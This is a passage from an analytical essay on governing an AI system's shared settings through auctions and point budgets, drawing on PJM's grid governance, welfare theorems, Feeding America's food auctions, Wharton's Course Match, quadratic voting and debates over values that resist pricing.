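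The owners' coalition has blocked capacity market reforms that might have lowered capacity costs and reserve margins, and the customers' coalition has blocked reforms that might have raised them. In February 2019, for example, a supplier proposed a compromise on reserve pricing that had broad support in a lower committee, but distributors and end-use customers defeated it in the Members Committee.

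Studies of Members Committee votes partly contradict the common complaint that suppliers control PJM. They show what Blumsack calls a "culture of 'no'", in which each side can preserve rules it likes and neither can easily change the rest, rather than one group consistently winning. That still favours whoever does well under the existing rules, and some of the research finds that the voting system favours the established companies that designed it.

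Lower committees add to the deadlock because they give each of a company's affiliates a vote, whereas affiliates have no vote in the Members Committee. Transmission owners have more than three times as many affiliates as voting members, so a proposal can do well in a lower committee and fail in the Members Committee.

About 60% of eligible members never voted in the Members Committee over a thirteen-year period. Following the process takes staff and technical knowledge, which a generating company can afford more easily than a small customer.

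Blumsack suggests lowering the threshold from 3.335 to 3.0, which would have let the 2019 compromise pass. Two sectors could then block a proposal only if their members were unanimous. He also suggests ranked voting, so that members have to say which option they prefer instead of rejecting each in turn.

Kiesling belongs to this network, and Blumsack cites a 2026 article of hers among the research suggesting that PJM's system adapts slowly and makes it harder for new technologies and companies to enter. Her proposal for AI governance needs an institution that can change the market's rules, and PJM shows how difficult it is to build such an institution.

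### Who may ask FERC to change a rule

A vote affects what PJM can do next. FERC must approve any change that significantly affects rates or terms of service, and the Federal Power Act provides two routes. Under section 205, PJM has to show only that its proposal is "just and reasonable". If it is, FERC generally has to accept it, even if the commissioners would have chosen something else. Under section 206, anyone can ask for a change, but they must first prove that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable. FERC then chooses the replacement.

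The right to file under section 205 is therefore valuable, and several bodies share it. PJM's board can file changes to the tariff on its own, but it needs the Members Committee's approval to file changes to another governing document, the operating agreement, which covers the energy market's rules, the voting system and the election of the board. Transmission owners have filing rights over some matters of their own and can also threaten to leave PJM, while the states have no filing rights.

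The members can veto most attempts to reduce their own power. The dispute behind the D.C. Circuit's *PJM Transmission Owners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026) illustrates the problem. PJM wanted to move its rules for planning new transmission lines from the operating agreement to the tariff, so that it could revise them without the members' consent. The members voted the idea down by a wide margin. PJM then took it to FERC, together with a package of amendments that the transmission owners had negotiated as a condition. One amendment would have let any owner who thought a filing broke certain terms of its agreement with PJM delay the filing by ten days and demand an arbiter.

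The package was meant to free PJM from one group's veto, but it included an amendment that would have given another group, the owners, undue influence over PJM. FERC rejected the package for that reason, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in June 2026.

PJM's members also elect the nine voting members of its board to three-year terms. RTO Insider reported that in 2025 the members declined to re-elect two of the board's members. One FERC commissioner, David LaCerte, believes that fear of dismissal keeps the board from using even the powers it has. PJM denies this and has given FERC a list of times its board acted independently.

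Christie made a broader objection in remarks published in Bacon's Rebellion's *PJM Technical Conference* (2025). He called PJM "an insiders' game" and compared it to a regional government for the grid, pointing out that none of the tens of millions of people who depend on it has ever voted for the people who run it.

### The dispute of 2026

PJM published the results of the 2028/29 auction on 14 July 2026. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the results compounded existing "alarm bells" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*). FERC had already called a conference on PJM's governance for 23 July, where Swett said that PJM faced "a grave legitimacy crisis", that market participants had lost confidence in its ability to make decisions, and that some transmission owners were openly discussing leaving. American Electric Power, a large utility, had said earlier in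 the year that it was considering leaving.

*FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026) reports that other commissioners complained that PJM's process was too complicated and opaque. Swett gave PJM and its members until the end of September to agree on reforms, or FERC would impose its own.

Three days before the conference, OPSI (2026), the organisation of the region's state regulators, had argued that its formal role should match its responsibility for protecting the public. When the states agree on how to resolve a capacity shortage or a dispute over transmission costs, OPSI wants PJM or the transmission owners to submit that solution to FERC in a form that FERC can accept.

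Lawyers disagree about whether FERC can reallocate filing rights. Kelliher, a former FERC chair, urges the agency in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205* (2026) to reject sharing those rights with the states. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* (2026) that FERC's authority over transmission allows it to reallocate filing rights and change the committee that nominates PJM's board.

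In August, PJM's managers made their own proposal in comments to FERC (PJM 2026). They asked for the power to file changes to the energy market and planning rules without the members' consent; members' votes on such matters would become advisory. Board members would serve a single nine-year term instead of three-year terms, so they would have less reason to fear the members who elect them. The states could have a proposal on capacity sent to FERC only if a supermajority of the states and a majority vote of the members supported it. PJM had also surveyed its voting members, and the 52 companies that replied showed little consensus on most questions.

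On 30 September the Members Committee considered three plans, one each from PJM's managers, the consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the members' plan. Power Play NJ (2026), in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator*, describes this plan as a weaker version of the other two, giving the states more of a voice but letting the companies block what the states want to file. Power Play NJ is an advocacy newsletter, but PJM also told FERC that the states did not find the plan satisfactory.

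State officials wrote to the board that PJM's members were trying to "retain and even expand power for themselves", Altenburg reports. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator speaking for a bipartisan group from across the region, accused the members of "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue". Maryland officials also said the changes were inadequate (Maryland Matters, *Maryland officials say changes to electric grid governance aren’t enough*, 2026). By 10 October, New Jersey's governor had joined a bipartisan coalition of governors seeking more say for the states (Knapp, *Governors unite to demand accountability from power grid operator PJM*, 2026).

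The members also had a case for keeping their authority. They pay for much of what PJM decides, their staff understand the rules, and a board that can ignore them might make expensive mistakes. But they were voting on how much authority they should keep, so the result was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted them.

FERC's main intervention since then has concerned data centres. In August PJM submitted a plan to make data centres bear more of the costs they cause, and on 9 October FERC blocked most of it, according to Consumers for a Better Grid. On 2 November, a month after the deadline, the same group was still urging FERC to reject the members' governance plan and impose a formal role for the states.

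### The Midwest operator's advisory model

Several participants at the July conference, including American Electric Power, wanted PJM to copy the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. MISO's members debate and vote, but the votes are advice and the board decides. The states also have a recognised organisation that can share in filing rights. Blumsack compares the arrangements of several operators:

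| Operator | Members' votes | Needed to pass | Role of the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Weighted by sector | 66.7% | No formal authority |
| New England | Weighted by sector | 60% on market rules | A committee with a defined role |
| New York | Weighted by sector | 58% on most items | Covers one state |
| MISO | Advisory | Board decides | A committee that shares some filing rights |
| California | No formal votes | Board decides | Covers one state |

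New York and New England use weighted votes much like PJM's, but researchers have not found the same degree of stalemate there. This suggests that PJM's high threshold and the states' lack of a role contribute more to its stalemate than voting itself.

An advisory process would probably let PJM act faster, but whether it would make PJM more legitimate is less clear. Households would still not choose the board, and the companies that now hold a veto would lose it. The research compares how well operators reach decisions and does not measure whether the public accepts them.

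MISO has also faced a milder political reaction than PJM, for a reason that has little to do with governance. Its capacity auction for the summer of 2025 cleared at $666.50 per megawatt-day, twice PJM's cap, though prices for the other seasons were far lower. The reaction was probably milder because most utilities in the Midwest own power plants under state regulation and buy little at the auction price. Their customers hardly notice the auction's results, which PJM's customers see on their bills.

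### The defence from long use

A defender of grid markets can point to how long they have lasted. PJM has used nodal prices since 1998. Every few minutes, it calculates which generators should run and which should stay idle, and those left idle comply without a hearing or a vote. Texas kept its market after the storm, and California rebuilt its own after the crisis of 2000. Even at the July conference, participants mostly wanted to change how PJM makes its rules, and few wanted to give up clearing by bids.

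Generators with opposed interests accept thousands of unfavourable results from the daily clearing because each expects to win at other times and can check the outcome against published rules. Premise 4 therefore seems to hold for generators, and for the energy market in ordinary conditions.

It is a weaker defence of the system as a whole. Generators join the market to make money and can close an unprofitable plant, but most households never chose to take part and cannot leave. Households may have stayed silent during the years of cheap capacity only because they hadn't noticed the auction. When acceptance did fail, governors could complain to FERC, Luminant could sue, and legislators could change the law. The markets survived partly because public bodies with their own authority could change a price or a rule.

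PJM also allows utilities to leave the capacity auction and secure their own supply instead, so a utility that dislikes the auction can stay on the grid without accepting its price. Between 2022 and 2025, this option covered more than 33,000 MW a year, including the Virginia territory of the utility Dominion.

### Who would write the rules for an AI mechanism

The clearing calculation can settle disputes that arise under the market's rules, such as which of two plants should run, but not disputes about the rules, because it takes them as given. For example, PJM's members and the states disagree about who should decide how much capacity to buy and who should pay for it, and they cannot express those views in their bids.

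The hospital network would face the same disagreements before it held its first auction. Somebody has to decide which groups may bid, which settings go on the menu, how many unchecked conversations a clinic may have and how high to cap each bid. These decisions can determine the winner. With the earlier valuations of setting X (patients +6, clinicians +3, insurer −8), X wins by 1. If the network decides that the insurer's interests are purely commercial and excludes it, X wins by 9. If it lets the insurer bid but excludes the clinicians because they are its own employees, Y wins by 2.

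The network could ask the stakeholders to bid on the rules as well, but that auction would need rules of its own. It could let them vote instead, as PJM does. Suppose patients, clinicians, the insurer and the regulator each had one vote, and a change needed more than two thirds of the total. Any two groups could then block a change, so the network's initial rules would tend to survive. Or the network could consult everybody and then decide for itself, as MISO does. Patients would then have to trust the network, which also pays for the assistant and employs the clinicians.

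A developer with a worldwide chatbot would find it even harder to get its rules accepted as legitimate. PJM has a list of members, a fixed territory and a federal regulator with a legal duty to review its rules. The developer's stakeholders live under many governments, and most of these stakeholders have never agreed to any procedure for making the rules. They also could not arrange a private alternative, as Dominion did, because the chatbot's settings are shared.

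Bids could still be used for narrower decisions once people accept the rules. A hospital whose patients already trust its ethics committee could let the committee decide which settings to allow and what limits to set, then use an auction to choose among the allowed settings. Patients would accept the rules because they trusted the committee, so the hospital would need to earn that trust before the auction.

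## Wealth, and equal budgets as a remedy

Patients who trust a hospital's ethics committee to write the rules might still object to an auction, because some can afford to bid far more than others. Premise 5 requires bids to weigh people fairly, but a bid in money measures *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay for an outcome. That amount depends on how much money the person has as well as how much the outcome matters to them.

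Suppose the medical assistant can refer only one more patient to a nurse today, and a cleaner with a serious illness and a lawyer with a minor complaint both bid for the appointment. Assume that the welfare a person gains from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to their income.

| | Cleaner | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Welfare gain from the appointment | 0.020 | 0.005 |
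| Welfare gain from one more dollar | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Highest bid | $400 | $1,000 |

Each bid *b* is the welfare gain *v* from the appointment divided by λ, the welfare gain from one more dollar:

$$b_i = \frac{v_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The lawyer wins the appointment, although it would do the cleaner four times as much good. Both bids are honest, so a payment rule that rewards honesty, such as VCG, would not help. The assumption that a dollar matters ten times as much to the cleaner is partly a value judgement, since nobody can measure one person's welfare against another's. But the lawyer would still win if a dollar mattered only five times as much to the cleaner.

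### The weights in a market outcome

Economists can state this effect exactly. Under the first welfare theorem, trade in complete and perfectly competitive markets leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If people also get less benefit from each further unit of a good, that outcome maximises a weighted sum of utilities:

$$\max \sum_i \alpha_i\, u_i(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

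Here *x* is what each person ends up with and *u* is the person's utility from it. Each person buys more of every good until the last dollar spent on it adds λ to their utility, so one more unit of a good adds λ times its price. If each person's utility is weighted by 1/λ, one more unit adds exactly its price to the weighted sum, whoever receives it. The sum is therefore at its maximum, because no transfer of goods between people can raise it. Since λ falls as people get richer, those who owned more at the start get larger weights. In the example, the lawyer's welfare counts ten times as much as the cleaner's.

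Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who applied this theorem to AI alignment, also note that it assumes people can trade everything, including effects on third parties, and that nobody has market power. An auction over an AI system's shared settings would meet neither condition, so it would probably have distortions besides the wealth weights.

These weights do less damage when rich and poor people are split between the options in similar ways, because the extra weight then falls on both sides and tends to cancel. They probably do more damage with setting X, under which the assistant mentions treatments the insurer does not normally cover, because patients who can pay for those treatments themselves gain the most from hearing about them. If poorer patients would rather have a short answer about the treatments they can get, X could win a money auction even when the poorer patients had more at stake.

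The cleaner gets nothing in return for losing the appointment, and a hospital cannot change the tax system. Both points count against the argument an economist might make, that governments should deal with inequality through taxes and let markets maximise total benefit.

A different remedy draws on the second welfare theorem, under which ideal markets can reach any final distribution a society wants if people start with the right endowments. Nobody can redistribute all wealth before an auction, but an operator can issue an *artificial currency* (bidding points with no use outside the mechanism) and decide how many points each person gets.

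### Dworkin's auction and equal budgets for AI agents

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described the best-known version in 1981. Shipwreck survivors have to divide up the resources of a desert island. Each receives the same number of clamshells to bid with, and an auctioneer sells the resources in lots. The auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to repeat the process, as *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes the procedure. The result should then pass an *envy test*, which means nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own.

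Dworkin used a market to define equality. In that market, someone who wants what everyone else wants pays more for it and so gets less of other things. The reason, according to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, is that the value of a person's share should reflect what others lose by not having it.

Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to their economy of AI agents. Every user would receive the same initial amount of the agents' currency to spend on shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority in a queue of tasks. They add that the currency might be exchangeable for ordinary money, under regulation. If users could buy it, rich users could buy larger budgets, and the wealth weights would return.

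The envy test suits resources that people use separately. Shared settings fail it whether people bid with points or money, because people who are charged envy those who get the same setting for free.

### How food banks bid for donated food

Equal and deliberately unequal budgets of points have been used in practice. Feeding America, a nonprofit, passes on about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it used a queue in which the next offer went to the food bank that had received the least relative to its needs, and refusing an offer counted the same as accepting it. In KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025), the economist Canice Prendergast recalls an Idaho director with a warehouse full of potatoes who kept getting food he did not need.

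Prendergast helped design the replacement and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Charging real money would have shown what each food bank wanted, but Feeding America feared that budgets would then depend on fundraising skill, so it created a currency called shares. A food bank's budget is proportional to its "Goal Factor", which is roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. Food banks submit sealed bids twice a day, and the highest bidder for each truckload pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day in proportion to the Goal Factor.

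Prendergast analysed 64,570 auctions from 2005 to 2011. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because food banks already had plenty of produce from other donors. Headquarters had previously treated all pounds of food as equal. Prendergast calls the food banks that tended to buy the cheaper kinds "food poor". They received 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than the old system would have given them. The "food rich" received less of both, partly because they left more of their shares unspent.

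This is good evidence that points can reveal differences in need that a central office cannot see. But the labels are based on what the food banks bought, so the figures do not directly show that the gains went to poorer people. The food supply also rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year, but Hurricane Katrina struck that summer and may have increased donations.

Many food bank directors disliked the idea of a market at first, mainly because they feared it would favour large food banks with more staff. The designers therefore let small food banks borrow shares and bid jointly. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit. The designers also set up a committee to hear appeals, but it had received none by the time Prendergast wrote. Prendergast had argued for a second-price auction, but the participants preferred a rule that was easier to understand. The auction was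 still running twice a day in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

### Course allocation at Wharton

Business schools use points to share out seats in popular courses. The Wharton School, which has about 1,700 MBA students, used to let them bid points for individual courses. Students who bid too high wasted points, and those who bid too low could miss a course they had enough points to get. In autumn 2013 Wharton switched to a system that Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe in *Course Match*.

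Students now report how much they want each course instead of placing bids, and software searches for prices at which every student gets the best timetable they can afford and no class is overfilled. Students in the same year get nearly equal budgets. Exactly equal budgets might not work, because if two students both wanted the last seat in a course, no price would let one afford it and not the other.

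| | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who rated the allocation as fair | 28% | 65% |
| Students satisfied with their own timetable | 45% | 64% |
| Second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses (autumn) | 32% | 13% |
| Inequality in the total price of second-year students' timetables (autumn) | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The first two rows count students who gave one of the top two scores on a seven-point scale. The last row is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every timetable is worth the same and 1 if one student has everything. The comparison is between different years, and students may have welcomed any replacement for an auction whose ratings had been falling. But the distribution of courses also became more equal, which students' relief at losing the auction cannot explain.

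### Quadratic voting

Truckloads and course seats are private goods, but *quadratic voting* applies points to shared decisions. Each voter gets a stock of "voice credits" to spend across many yes-or-no decisions. Casting *v* votes on a decision takes *v*² credits, and the side with more votes wins.

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, explain why the cost is squared. Suppose that getting X instead of Y is worth *U* credits to a voter, who believes that each extra vote raises the chance of X by *p*. The voter chooses *v* to maximise

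$$p\,U\,v - v^2$$

which gives

$$v = \frac{pU}{2}$$

Each voter therefore buys votes in proportion to how much they care. The vote total is then proportional to the sum of the valuations, provided everyone has the same *p*. No other cost rule has this property. If each vote cost the same, a voter who cared slightly more than the rest would buy vastly more votes. If the cost rose much faster than the square of the number of votes, everybody would buy about one vote, as in an ordinary election.

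Suppose the hospital's three representatives each have 200 credits for the year, and one unit in the earlier valuations is worth 20 credits. Each believes that an extra vote changes the chance of winning by 10 percentage points.

| Representative | Value of X over Y | Value in credits | Votes | Cost | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | +6 | +120 | 6 for X | 36 | 164 |
| Clinicians | +3 | +60 | 3 for X | 9 | 191 |
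| Insurer | −8 | −160 | 8 for Y | 64 | 136 |

X, the outcome with the highest total value, wins by nine votes to eight. The insurer loses and spends more credits than the two winners combined.

With so few voters, the result is fragile. If the insurer could predict the other votes, it would spend another 36 credits on two more votes to avoid a loss worth 160. Lalley and Weyl's argument requires voters to treat *p* as fixed, which is more realistic in a large group. They report that, under certain conditions, the welfare lost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N* as the number of voters *N* grows. In laboratory experiments, votes were roughly proportional to values, with some noise. Lalley and Weyl still regard high-stakes political uses as speculative and recommend smaller trials first.

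The proof also assumes that society has already distributed the credits fairly, for example by dividing them equally. The total value in credits is the right thing to maximise only if that assumption holds. Quadratic voting therefore requires premise 5 to be satisfied in advance.

### What points lose by having no outside use

People exaggerate less when they bid money, because they can spend what they save on something else. Suppose the cleaner and the lawyer each have 100 points and bid for a single appointment with the nurse. Neither has any other use for the points, so both bid 100, and the operator can't tell from the bids who needs the appointment more.

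Bids in points carry information only if people expect to want the points later. Prendergast thinks that Feeding America's system worked because over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that finds nothing it wants can wait. He thinks it also helped that food banks expect to keep taking part indefinitely. A patient who uses a medical assistant for one illness has little reason to save points. The hospital could put 50 settings to a vote at once, so that points spent on one would be unavailable for the others. This would help, but patients would have to form views on all 50.

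According to *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), researchers turned to points partly to get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. One approach converts a mechanism that uses money into one that uses points. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) does this for public goods, which are the closest match to shared settings. Each participant starts with a budget for a fixed number of rounds. In every round, the operator runs the original mechanism on the participants' reports and deducts the resulting payments in points. Once a participant's balance falls below the largest payment the mechanism could charge, the operator treats all their later reports as zero. A participant who cared a lot about early decisions could therefore have no say in later ones.

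Choosing the size of the budgets is also difficult. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a general conversion method in which a planner estimates how much money each user would have spent and gives them a similar number of points. If the planner used what people would actually pay, rich people would get larger budgets, which defeats the purpose. Even if the planner measured value in some fairer unit, the budgets would generally differ between people. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) adds that such methods require knowing in advance how participants' values are distributed, and that it is unclear how to adapt them when nobody knows this.

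Some guarantees require less of participants. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies a rule under which a buyer's chance of getting an item depends on the credits that each buyer puts on it. Its guarantee for buyers' welfare holds at every equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on which one participants reach. But the paper also allows a personalised budget for each buyer, and it concerns items that go to individual buyers.

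### Equal points and unequal agents

Equal budgets do not give people equal skill at spending them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable AI agents may bid more effectively, and cite early research in which stronger assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A person who can afford a better agent would then get more from the same number of points.

The operator could give everyone the same agent, or bid for them itself, as Course Match does. Participants would then only have to say what they want. *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?* (Budish and Kessler, 2017) tested whether people could do this. Wharton students reported their preferences accurately enough for the system to bring benefits, but their mistakes still did meaningful harm. Patients describing how they want an assistant to behave would have a harder task than students rating courses, and patients with good advice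 would probably do it better.

A stronger agent might also discover which false reports would benefit it. Course Match is strategyproof in the large, but Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* that this guarantee has little bearing on a real school, because the number of students would have to be doubly exponential in the number of courses. They therefore used software to search for false reports that would help a student, with a faster version of the system and real preferences from three schools. The software found few or none at two of the schools. At the third it found a simple and effective one that the researchers had failed to predict in more than a year of work.

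They then added a rule that made successful lies much harder to find. This is encouraging because an operator can use the same kind of search to find weaknesses before participants do. But the operator would have to keep searching as agents improved, and the search program they used was much simpler than today's AI agents.

### Who gets a budget

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a participant. Suppose the hospital network has 20,000 patients and 400 clinicians. If every person gets 100 points, patients hold 98% of the two groups' combined points. If each group gets the same total and divides it equally among its members, a clinician has 50 times as many points as a patient. The developer faced the same choice when recruiting raters.

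The insurer's budget is harder to set because the insurer is not a person. Its losses eventually fall on its owners and on the members who pay premiums. Some of those members are patients who already have budgets, so giving the insurer a full share would count them twice, but giving it no points would ignore the other members.

Parents could spend points on behalf of their children. A family with four children would then have more influence than a couple with none, which may be right if the points serve the children's interests. But the operator could not easily tell whether they did. For example, a parent might spend a teenager's points to stop the assistant from answering questions about contraception that the teenager wants to ask.

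Future people cannot bid, although a developer's choices may affect them. A trustee could bid for them, but they may vastly outnumber people alive today. If they do, giving each of them an equal budget would let the trustee decide everything. A smaller budget would reflect somebody's judgement about how much future people should count, and no auction among the living could settle that fairly.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their auction leaves out anyone who has no AI agent or does not want one to take part, and they say that other mechanisms would have to represent these people. They also suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a unique human, such as an iris scan or connections to people whose identity is already verified. Such checks would make it harder for one person to claim several budgets, but they could not show whether that person has a stake in the decision.

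### Budgets weighted by need

Equal budgets have a flaw even among adults who all take part and bid well. Suppose a chronically ill patient and a healthy one each divide 100 points between two settings, in proportion to what is at stake for them in each.

| | Stake in setting 1 | Stake in setting 2 | Points on setting 1 | Points on setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically ill patient | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
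| Healthy patient | 1 | 3 | 25 | 75 |

If they disagree about setting 2, the healthy patient wins by 75 points to 50, despite having less than a third as much at stake. In general, a person *i* with budget *B* and stakes *v* puts the following number of points on setting *j*:

$$b_{ij} = B_i \times \frac{v_{ij}}{\sum_k v_{ik}}$$

Points therefore show which settings matter most to a given person, but not whether the whole set matters more to one person than to another. With equal budgets, people with the most at stake overall get the least influence per unit of stake. Money lets people express large stakes, but only if they can afford to.

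Dworkin recognised that a disabled survivor with an equal share of clamshells may still be much worse off than the others, so he added an imaginary insurance market. People would decide how much cover to buy against disability without knowing their own risk, and society would compensate disabled people accordingly.

Designers of an artificial currency can make a similar correction by giving larger budgets to people with greater needs. Feeding America has done this from the start, and its formula also distinguishes between people below the poverty line and those slightly above it. Wharton gives second-year students larger budgets than first-years. Neither institution found that unequal budgets made the system unworkable.

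An operator could also keep real money and weight the bids. If the hospital multiplied the cleaner's bid by ten, the cleaner would beat the lawyer by $4,000 to $1,000. If the winner had to pay the lowest bid that would still have won, the cleaner would pay $100. Bidding honestly would still be the best strategy as long as bidders could not influence their own weights. However, the hospital would have to check everyone's income, and people would have a reason to hide it.

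Published budgets or weights would be better than weights that nobody chose, like those behind OpenAI's April 2025 update. A hospital that published a table of budgets would have to defend each line. People could see how much influence they had and argue for more.

They would also have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Feeding America largely avoids this because the number of poor people in an area is on record, and a food bank cannot change it by asking for more. The hospital could likewise use diagnoses, giving more points to patients with serious long-term illnesses. It is much less clear what record a developer could use to decide who needs more influence over how a chatbot discusses religion or abortion, and people who disagree about those subjects would probably disagree about the budgets too.

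## Values that do not fit into a bid

Even with a fair table of budgets, the market can only take account of what people put into their bids. Premise 6 is that everything that matters about an AI system's behaviour can go into a bid. But a bid is a number, and some philosophers doubt that numbers can capture how people value things.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose the hospital network must decide whether its assistant should volunteer survival figures to patients with advanced cancer or wait until they ask. A patient may find the first option more honest and the second kinder, and think that neither is better overall.

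An operator would probably record this as a bid of zero, meaning that the two settings are equally good. But if they were exactly equal, any small improvement would tip the balance. Suppose the network adds a clear chart to the survival figures. The patient prefers the figures with the chart to the figures without it, yet still does not think them better than waiting. Let *a* be volunteering the figures, *a⁺* volunteering them with the chart, and *b* waiting. If *a* and *b* had equal value, then

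$$v(a^+) > v(a) = v(b)$$

and the patient would have to prefer the chart to waiting. Giving *a* a higher or lower value than *b* would also contradict what the patient thinks, so no set of numbers fits.

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used this argument. Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* separates incomparability from incommensurability, which is only the lack of a shared scale of measurement. Chang thinks that many hard choices are between options that are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

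Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a machine may flip a coin if it is uncertain or if its options are incomparable, but not if they are on a par. In that case, it should recognise that they are on a par and ask a human to choose.

Other philosophers think the patient's difficulty is only vagueness about what "better overall" means. This would be hard to settle from data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that raters choosing between two answers generally have no way to say they cannot compare them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. They may prefer Lisbon, have picked it arbitrarily, or have come to prefer it after further thought, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Adding a "cannot compare" button would help only if people could reliably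 tell being unable to compare from being indifferent or uncertain.

A clearing mechanism could accept a range instead of a number. Suppose clinicians value setting X at 3 more than setting Y, the insurer values it at 8 less, and the patients, instead of bidding +6, say only that it is worth between 2 and 10 more. The total lies between −3 and +5, so the calculation cannot settle the choice and a person has to make it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that asking humans about every decision does not scale. That is less of a problem for a shared setting, where one decision covers thousands of conversations. But the people making that decision would need some authority other than the bids.

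### Goods that a price may damage

Raz also argued that valuing some things properly involves refusing certain comparisons. In this view, someone who would name a price for abandoning a friend has misunderstood friendship. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued that people should value different goods in different ways, not just to different degrees, and that markets suit only some goods. Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) adds that buying and selling a good can corrupt it.

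Auctioning control over medical advice may make the advice less valuable to patients. Suppose an insurer wins the auction and the assistant lists covered treatments first. A doctor might have chosen the same order for medical reasons, but a patient who knows that the insurer paid for it has a reason to trust it less. The auction itself causes this loss, so a list of what each setting is worth would omit it.

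The best-known evidence that prices can change behaviour in this way comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes arrived late, which forced a teacher to stay. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The averages below come from the figures for each centre.

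| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Many people take this to show that a price replaced the parents' sense of obligation, but Gneezy and Rustichini give more attention to a different explanation. In their account, parents had feared an unknown penalty if they were late too often, because the contract did not mention lateness. Once the fine was introduced, they knew that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. If that is right, parents changed their behavior because they learned what the penalty was, and the study gives little support to Sandel.

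*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and again found that lateness rose and stayed high. In later survey experiments, online workers read about a similar day-care centre and said what they would do. Fines reduced lateness in their answers, but only while the fine lasted, and there was very little sign that it had weakened social motives. People may not predict their own behaviour well, so the field studies probably deserve more weight. But both field studies tested the same small fine, so they do not show that prices usually backfire.

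Offers of money can also make a conflict worse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. More than 80% of the refugees, 54% of the students and 46% of the settlers were absolutists, who rejected a compromise over land, Jerusalem or the right of return however great the benefit to their people.

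One version of a deal asked settlers to accept withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank. Another added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In general, adding money or another material benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Other participants became less opposed, as an economist would expect. A symbolic concession by the other side reduced the absolutists' anger. Among the Palestinian students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

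Any mechanism that compensates losers could have trouble with moral objections. Paying the insurer 8 to accept setting X should work because its loss is mostly money, but offering a religious patients' group money to accept a new default on abortion might turn disagreement into outrage.

Ginges and colleagues also report a rival interpretation from laboratory research, that such values are only "pseudosacred" and people will compromise on them once the stakes are high enough. The deals in their own study were hypothetical, so the results do not show how people would respond to a real offer.

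Attitudes to paying kidney donors suggest that each description fits some people. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 Americans whether they would replace the current ban on paying donors with a system that pays them. About 21% opposed payment however many extra transplants it would bring, and 46% favoured it even if it brought none. Another 18% switched from opposition to support if it brought enough extra transplants.

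Some of the firm opponents also acted on their view. When participants could gain or lose money depending on whether the researchers donated to a foundation that supports payment, 21.4% of firm opponents agreed to a donation, compared with 42.9% of the others.

Support for paying donors was also about 15 percentage points lower if the patient paid than if a public agency did, mainly because people thought it unfair for patients to pay for an organ. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, another experiment by the same economists, found that the median participant would accept public payment if it raised the kidney supply by six percentage points, but private payment only if it raised the supply by thirty. A market for AI settings might therefore offend fewer people if a public fund made the payments, though the firm opponents would presumably still object.

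### Rights that should limit a trade

Suppose the assistant works out from a conversation that a patient has probably inherited a serious disease. Telling the patient's insurer would save each of its 20,000 members $4 in premiums and cost the patient the equivalent of $50,000. The net benefit is $80,000 − $50,000 = $30,000, so the assistant would tell the insurer if it followed a clearing calculation.

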